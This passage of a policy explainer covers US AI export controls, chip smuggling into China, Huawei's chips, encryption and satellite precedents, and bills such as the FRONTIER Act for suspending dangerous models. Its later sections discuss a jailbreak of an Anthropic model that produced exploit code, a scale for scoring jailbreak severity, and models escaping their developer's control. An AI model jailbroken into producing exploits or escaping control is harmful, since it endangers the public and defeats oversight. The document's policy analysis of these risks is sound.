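- In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case in Texas involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.
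- In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. They alleged that a South-East Asian buyer had taken about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China.

Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is wide enough to support very different views of how well the controls work. A supply of 140,000 chips would have been substantial for Chinese developers, but it was a small fraction of what American companies were buying.

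Offshore computing and smuggling weaken the controls but do not cancel them. The Chinese company pays middlemen, moves its data slowly and may lose its access to this computing power if the rules change, as they did in November. It also still depends on American chips, which Washington can restrict.

### Chinese chips

Domestic chips would remove that dependence. Huawei is China's leading chip designer, and its Ascend 910C has roughly three-quarters of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but uses nearly four times as much electricity. China can accept the higher electricity use more easily than most countries because it has plenty of power.

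Making enough chips has been the harder problem. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Those chips would equal about 150,000 H100s, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one approved company install in a single country by 2027. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and the fast memory that AI chips need has also been in short supply.

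Chinese developers are nevertheless using local hardware productively. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors, and the model matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. Triolo told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began in October 2022. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia.

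LongCat shows that a large Chinese model no longer has to depend on American chips, but not that China has enough of its own chips to replace them everywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions after K3's launch because demand brought it close to its capacity limit. Moonshot has since discussed letting Microsoft, Amazon and Google host K3 for a share of the revenue. If those talks succeed, American data centres will supply some of the capacity that Moonshot lacks.

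### National AI programmes

Other governments also want models that Washington cannot switch off. South Korea has a state-backed competition to develop Korean models, and India, Japan and the Gulf states are funding their own programmes. In response to the June order, Sung Kim, the founder of the Korean developer Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and said the country should become as self-reliant in it as possible.

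Most of these projects build on existing models. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen, and Singapore moved its main SEA-LION model, designed for South-East Asian languages, to a Qwen3 base. More than a third of the national projects that use an open base model use an American one, according to National Law Review. South Korea reportedly dropped Naver, one of its largest internet companies, from its national programme because it had relied on components trained elsewhere.

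A government that adapts Qwen holds the weights, so neither Alibaba nor Beijing can withdraw that version. But it depends on the next release for improvements, and it usually runs the model on Nvidia chips. A country that doesn't rely on hosted American models can therefore still be exposed to American chip controls.

Most of these programmes began before June 2026, and governments have other reasons for them, including language and local industry. The order gave their supporters a good example to cite. It is too early to tell whether the order also led to better-funded or more capable models.

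### Developers and researchers

A frontier developer would find it difficult to leave the United States. It would need new data centres, and American export law would still cover its chips and any controlled technology it took with it. It would also be further from its investors and largest customers. No leading American developer has announced a move because of the restrictions.

Researchers can move more easily. Kishore Khandavalli, who runs two software companies, told TechTarget that many of the people building American AI are foreign nationals, and that nationality rules could weaken this advantage. The June order locked Anthropic's foreign staff out of their company's models for two weeks. Nobody has shown that any of them left because of it, and such a short episode might not appear in migration figures.

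Some of the movement has been out of China. Manus, a startup founded in China whose AI agent relied on Claude, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A company that depends on American models or investors has a reason to leave China, at least if its owners can satisfy the American rules.

### Two precedents

People who expect relocation often point to American controls on encryption in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or less. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours using a network of university computers. American customers could get 128-bit software, but some companies sold the weak version to everybody to avoid maintaining two, so the control also reduced security at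 home.

When the United States limited encryption exports, foreign companies supplied alternatives. Researchers at George Washington University and a security company counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, up 22% in about 18 months. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the researchers judged foreign products comparable to American ones on average. American developers also moved work abroad. RSA, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary that year and hired two local programmers who had written a widely used encryption library. The US government removed most of the export limits in January 2000.

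Encryption resembles open-weight models more than hosted ones. A skilled programmer could write a strong encryption product from published mathematics, and anyone could copy it almost for free. A foreign company that wants to replace Mythos needs thousands of chips and a large research team. But once somebody publishes comparable weights, officials face much the same problem they faced with encryption in the 1990s. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can then work only at certain chokepoints.

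Commercial satellites resemble frontier models more closely, because they are expensive and few companies make them. Congress moved them to the munitions list in March 1999, after American companies had shared technical information with China while investigating failed rocket launches. Even buyers in friendly countries then needed a State Department licence, as did foreign manufacturers that used American parts. The Aerospace Industries Association later calculated that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

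That comparison exaggerates the effect of the law because it starts four years before the transfer and includes the collapse of the telecommunications boom around 2001, which sharply reduced orders. European manufacturers had also been improving for years, and the association was campaigning to loosen the rules. Still, some of the substitution was clearly deliberate. A French manufacturer advertised satellites free of controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2007. American investigators later found that the line had contained controlled American components, which a supplier had misclassified. In 2014 the United States returned most commercial satellites to the more flexible Commerce Department rules but kept the ban on sending them to China.

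The rule on American parts most closely resembles chip controls, where a foreign company can escape US law only by designing out American technology. Customers of a hosted model can leave much faster than satellite buyers, who wait years for delivery. A programmer can switch software from Claude to another API in an afternoon, if the other model is good enough. Customers can return just as quickly, whereas a company that ordered a French satellite was committed for perhaps 15 years. A short interruption like the one in June may therefore do less lasting damage than one would expect from the satellite figures. Repeated interruptions could be worse, since customers would start designing their systems around other suppliers.

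Both controls partly worked. Weak exported encryption made spying easier for a time, and China's launch industry lost most of its foreign commercial business for several years. But American companies lost sales because of the controls.

### Would rivals have done it anyway?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the most prominent person to argue that controls create competitors. In May 2025 he called the chip restrictions a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%. By October he said it was zero. He worries that Chinese programmers will write for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that the money Nvidia would have earned will pay for Huawei's research. He has also applied this argument to models. On 24 July 2026, in his first personal post on X, he called for lighter regulation, promoted open models and attached a letter from 25 companies.

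David Sacks has similarly argued that if Washington makes American technology hard for countries other than China to buy, Gulf and Asian governments will turn to Huawei, and Chinese standards will spread with its equipment. He would rather have the world build on American chips and models, subject to security conditions. Chen thinks the June order had the effect Sacks feared, because a government in Singapore or India cannot plan around access that may end suddenly.

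Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, and open models help it because whoever runs them needs hardware. That interest doesn't make Huang wrong about incentives, since a protected home market is valuable to Huawei.

The main reply is that China would have replaced American chips anyway. Beijing set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the broad chip controls. More recently, after Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. If Beijing limits American chips even when they are available, unrestricted exports would not have preserved Nvidia's market for long, and they would have given Chinese developers better hardware in the meantime.

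The timing is not fully conclusive, because Washington had already restricted Huawei in May 2019. The 2022 controls then made domestic chips, already a government ambition, an urgent need for private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had preferred Nvidia. The controls probably sped up a substitution that China had already planned and made more companies willing to buy domestic chips.

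The reply is weaker for models, because users in places like Berlin and Bangalore were not under a national plan to stop using Claude. But cheap Chinese models were already attracting them, so the restriction was at most one of several reasons to switch.

### Slower and elsewhere at once

Export controls can slow development and also move it elsewhere, because substitutes usually replace only part of the lost computing power. Suppose a Chinese developer wants 100,000 H100s and the controls stop it from buying any. It rents the equivalent of 20,000 in Malaysia and buys Huawei chips equivalent to another 30,000. All its spending has shifted away from buying directly from Nvidia, and it has half the computing power it wanted.

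Huang's figures measure the first of these effects, and the capability gap partly reflects the second. A fall in Nvidia's Chinese market share to zero doesn't show whether China has a severe shortage of chips. To judge that, one would need to know the total computing power available to Chinese developers, including what they rent and smuggle.

The balance can also change over time. At first, export controls take away chips that the targeted country cannot replace, but the factories and software built in response may later supply more than the controls remove. Supporters who expect dangerous capabilities within a few years will care mostly about the early shortage, while anyone who expects a competition lasting decades has more reason to worry about the growth of suppliers such as Huawei.

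A chip rule may slow a laboratory in Beijing while its cheap model wins customers in Chicago, because developing a frontier model and serving a popular one require different things. But a shortage of computing power can also limit how many customers a laboratory serves. Moonshot paused subscriptions when K3 attracted more users than the company had the computing power to serve.

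## How could the two kinds of limit be better combined?

Several proposals would let developers make ordinary decisions about access and give the government a defined power to overrule them when a model is too dangerous. None had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ mainly in how much officials must prove before a model goes offline and how soon an independent reviewer checks their reasons. The two most detailed bills could still allow another export order like the one in June.

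### A power to block a model

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Under its text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the AI Diffusion Rule.

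Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. Under these, the government could block training as well as release, "subject to a defined administrative process", according to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). That appears to give officials more power than Anthropic's October draft did. OpenAI's June plan gives them less power because its evaluators could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

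The Atlantic Council has proposed three reforms to the existing process. Commerce would publish its criteria for restricting a model, CAISI would evaluate models before BIS could act, and Congress would set a standard of evidence for emergency orders.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outpace safeguards | Broad, ongoing harm |
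| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge | Government | BIS, after a CAISI finding |
| Speed | Immediate; first order lasts up to 45 days | Evaluator reports a risk within 72 hours, then Commerce goes to court | Checks before training, internal use or release | Published notice period; order expires after 30 days unless renewed |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Independent evaluation | Risk assessments and mandatory tests | Written finding, sent to Congress within 48 hours |
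| Appeal | Hearing, then court | Court decides before any suspension | Administrative process | Published appeal process |
| Foreigners | Order may single out "categories of persons" | Export controls remain | Tighter controls on China | Objects to suspending a model for all foreigners |

The 50-casualty threshold comes from California law. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that was useful mainly for fraud. The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty threshold but covers more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

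### How June would have gone

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 12 June, Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline that evening, because a provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. But he would have had to give Anthropic a chance to respond and fix the problem first, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would have had to describe the danger and what would end the restriction. Anthropic could also have demanded a hearing and seen all the information he relied on.

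The hearing might have come too late to help. Commerce would have 30 days to decide after the developer applied, and until it issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so the shutdown could have ended without a ruling. A model could be offline for up to 135 days, 45 under a provisional order and 90 under a final one, before Commerce had to make a new finding. The developer could at least ask a court to overturn the final order as arbitrary, a challenge that existing export law mostly prevents.

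The bill adopts much of the incremental-risk approach. For weapons, including cyber weapons, it counts only help "not otherwise publicly available", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have met that threshold, because Anthropic found that models already on sale could do the same work.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction on that ground. But Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, that the models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could give the same reason and use export law again, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

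Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would have had to approve a shutdown first. One critic, Nathan Calvin, says the Commerce Department would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He adds that weaker powers might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch to use shutdown powers responsibly. thezvi quotes both in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

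Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the role of the courts on similar grounds, comparing it to the way judges handle urgent dangers in workplaces. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replied that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue later.

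For a hosted model, thezvi's order of restricting first and reviewing afterward makes sense, because a company can switch the model back on but nobody can undo an attack. The June shutdown shows why the review should follow quickly. A provisional order that a judge had to review within a few days would address both concerns, but the FRONTIER Act delays court review and Anthropic's draft requires it in advance.

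Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls. The draft reportedly bars every agency except Commerce from halting a model, but Commerce also runs export controls, so it could apparently avoid the judge by sending another is-informed letter.

The Atlantic Council's standard would have been the hardest to meet. In June officials had evidence of a bypass but had published no evidence of harm, so they probably could not have acted. The standard would protect customers well, but it is poorly suited to a power meant to prevent the first attack. The council's reporting rule would have been useful in any case, because Congress would have received a written explanation by 14 June, four days before House members wrote to ask for one.

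### Public thresholds and secret tests

The tests and the threshold for review are both secret under the current voluntary framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to release a model as capable as Mythos.

The Atlantic Council suggests that the government publish the criteria and classify only some technical details. For example, the government could announce that it will review any model able to take over a well-defended company network without human help, but keep the test network secret. Developers would know which ability mattered without being able to train a model for that particular test.

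Outsiders would still have to trust the government's results. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards. They could give a second opinion on classified work, though they depend on government money. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

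The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a restriction, so it wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer. The FRONTIER Act would make some disclosure compulsory. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers with access to internal records, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

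### Scoring a jailbreak

None of these procedures determines how serious a jailbreak is. On Anthropic's proposed scale, capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

The table applies the scale to what Anthropic and others have published about Amazon's findings. The scores are estimates.

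| Criterion | What earns a high score | Published facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It greatly speeds up even experts, compared with existing tools | Weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same exploit code | Low |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | It found several flaws and produced one exploit; nobody had found a universal jailbreak | Low |
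| Ease of weaponisation | It works within one or two attempts and needs little skill | One exploit worked as a demonstration, but the flaws were reportedly known and patched; the number of attempts is unpublished | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known and online | Skilled researchers found it within days, but it was not public | Medium |

Under the scale, the recommended response would have been for Anthropic to improve its classifier and tell the government while keeping Fable 5 online. Anthropic reserves its fastest response for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, and nobody reported anything like that in June.

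The June proposal gave no formula for combining the four scores, and the choice of formula could change the advice. Suppose each criterion gets between 0 and 3 points, and Amazon's jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 2 for each of the other two. Adding the scores gives 5 out of 12, which suggests a moderate problem. Multiplying them gives 0, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would never count as dangerous.

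Officials might also dispute the zero for capability gain, because they were worried about variations on the technique. Scoring it as 3 would raise the total to 8. Testers could address this concern better by also spending a few days trying variations and scoring the worst result.

The score for capability gain is based on Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic proposed the scale after the shutdown, in the same post as the test results. An independent body should therefore do the scoring.

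### Models that anyone can download

The jailbreak scale is of little use for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards. Export controls on these models have to work at what Khawam calls chokepoints.

The earliest such point is before publication. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model, whether its weights were open or closed. The voluntary framework does not cover open models.

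Washington can restrict Chinese developers mainly by limiting their access to what they need to build a model. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants better protection for model weights and trade secrets, and stronger measures against distillation. These controls could delay a Chinese open model, but they could not recall one that had already been released.

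Access to the largest open models could also be restricted through the companies that host them. Stored at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so it would take 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Most users therefore rely on a hosting company. A FRONTIER order would bind anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, which would probably include an American cloud company that shared revenue with the developer. It might not bind a host that had only downloaded the model. Smaller models are harder to control this way because people can run them on their own machines.

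The bill would also extend an order to later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. This could stop an American company from evading an order through distillation, but it would be much harder to enforce against a laboratory in Shanghai.

### Access for allies

The proposals focus more on stopping foreign users than on helping them. Part of a draft Great American AI Act would direct NIST and the Energy Department to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on research and technical standards, according to LawAI. That could help allies trust each other's tests, but it would not in itself give a French hospital access to Mythos.

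Published criteria for trusted partners would help more directly if officials applied them to foreign organisations. An Italian grid operator could see what security it needed, and its government could help check that it qualified. Commerce could also include organisations in allied countries on the kind of approved list it used for Mythos 5 on 26 June. In return, Washington would presumably want allied governments to prevent diversion, as it did under the AI Diffusion Rule.

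Under the FRONTIER Act, an order may apply to particular "categories of persons", so Commerce could exempt vetted hospitals abroad or exclude all foreigners again. Congress could reduce the risk of another blanket exclusion by making officials justify any distinction based on nationality.

### The case against

David Sacks expects any system of required testing to become slow and favour established companies. In August he called a proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He pointed out that federal agencies take years to approve new medicines and aircraft and predicted that China would win as a result, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

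Hot Air also accuses Amodei of wanting outside auditors who have personal or financial ties to Anthropic. Some people who don't oppose regulation also fear regulatory capture. Fist and Khan's group at the Institute for Progress, which supports preparing for a slowdown, warns against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies (Fist and colleagues).

Supporters can answer that the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier. The bill also does not make companies wait for approval before each release, so Sacks' complaint about queues applies better to the mandatory government review that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants and to Amodei's mandatory tests.

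Licensed verifiers could still become a bottleneck. amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, compares the risk to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. But Bullock criticises Anthropic's draft for not requiring licences, because unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. Commerce would have to license enough verifiers to avoid delays while refusing the lax ones. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report on the market for verifiers every year.

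The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that supporters want to use private verifiers instead of just funding CAISI because, they say, the necessary tests do not exist yet. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but suspects an uncooperative company could game them without much difficulty.

Another objection is that officials might abuse a power to shut models down. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the regulator, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This objection is weaker because officials already have that power. In June they used export law to shut down two models without a public finding, a hearing or an expiry date. A law that required all three would make abuse harder, provided it also stopped officials from using export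 law to shut models down.

No such law can do much once an open model has comparable abilities. Blocking a closed model would then mostly hurt its legitimate users. Supporters reply that even a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix flaws. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this. Its limit on publicly available help would make it harder to restrict a model for its weapons knowledge as open models caught up, but the government could still act if a model escaped its developer's control.

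### Who else has to act

On its own, the United States could publish thresholds, guarantee hearings and adopt a jailbreak scale. It could also give allies access, although screening foreign users would be easier with their governments' help. Controls on chipmaking equipment depend much more on other countries, especially the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the machines.

A slowdown by American developers also depends partly on China. Amodei thinks the leading American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If his proposed 60- to 90-day waiting period delayed American developers by about two months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, they would lose a third of a six-month lead, or a sixth of a 12-month one, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

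Amodei says any agreement with China to slow down would have to address the risk of a government secretly breaking it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Fist and colleagues want the United States to develop ways to verify AI agreements between governments that do not trust each other. So far, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of a limit on development.

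Even the domestic proposals face difficult votes. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the House, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it by early January. In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump. Wiblin expects stronger export controls on China to win bipartisan support more easily, so Congress may tighten those before it agrees on who can shut down an American model.
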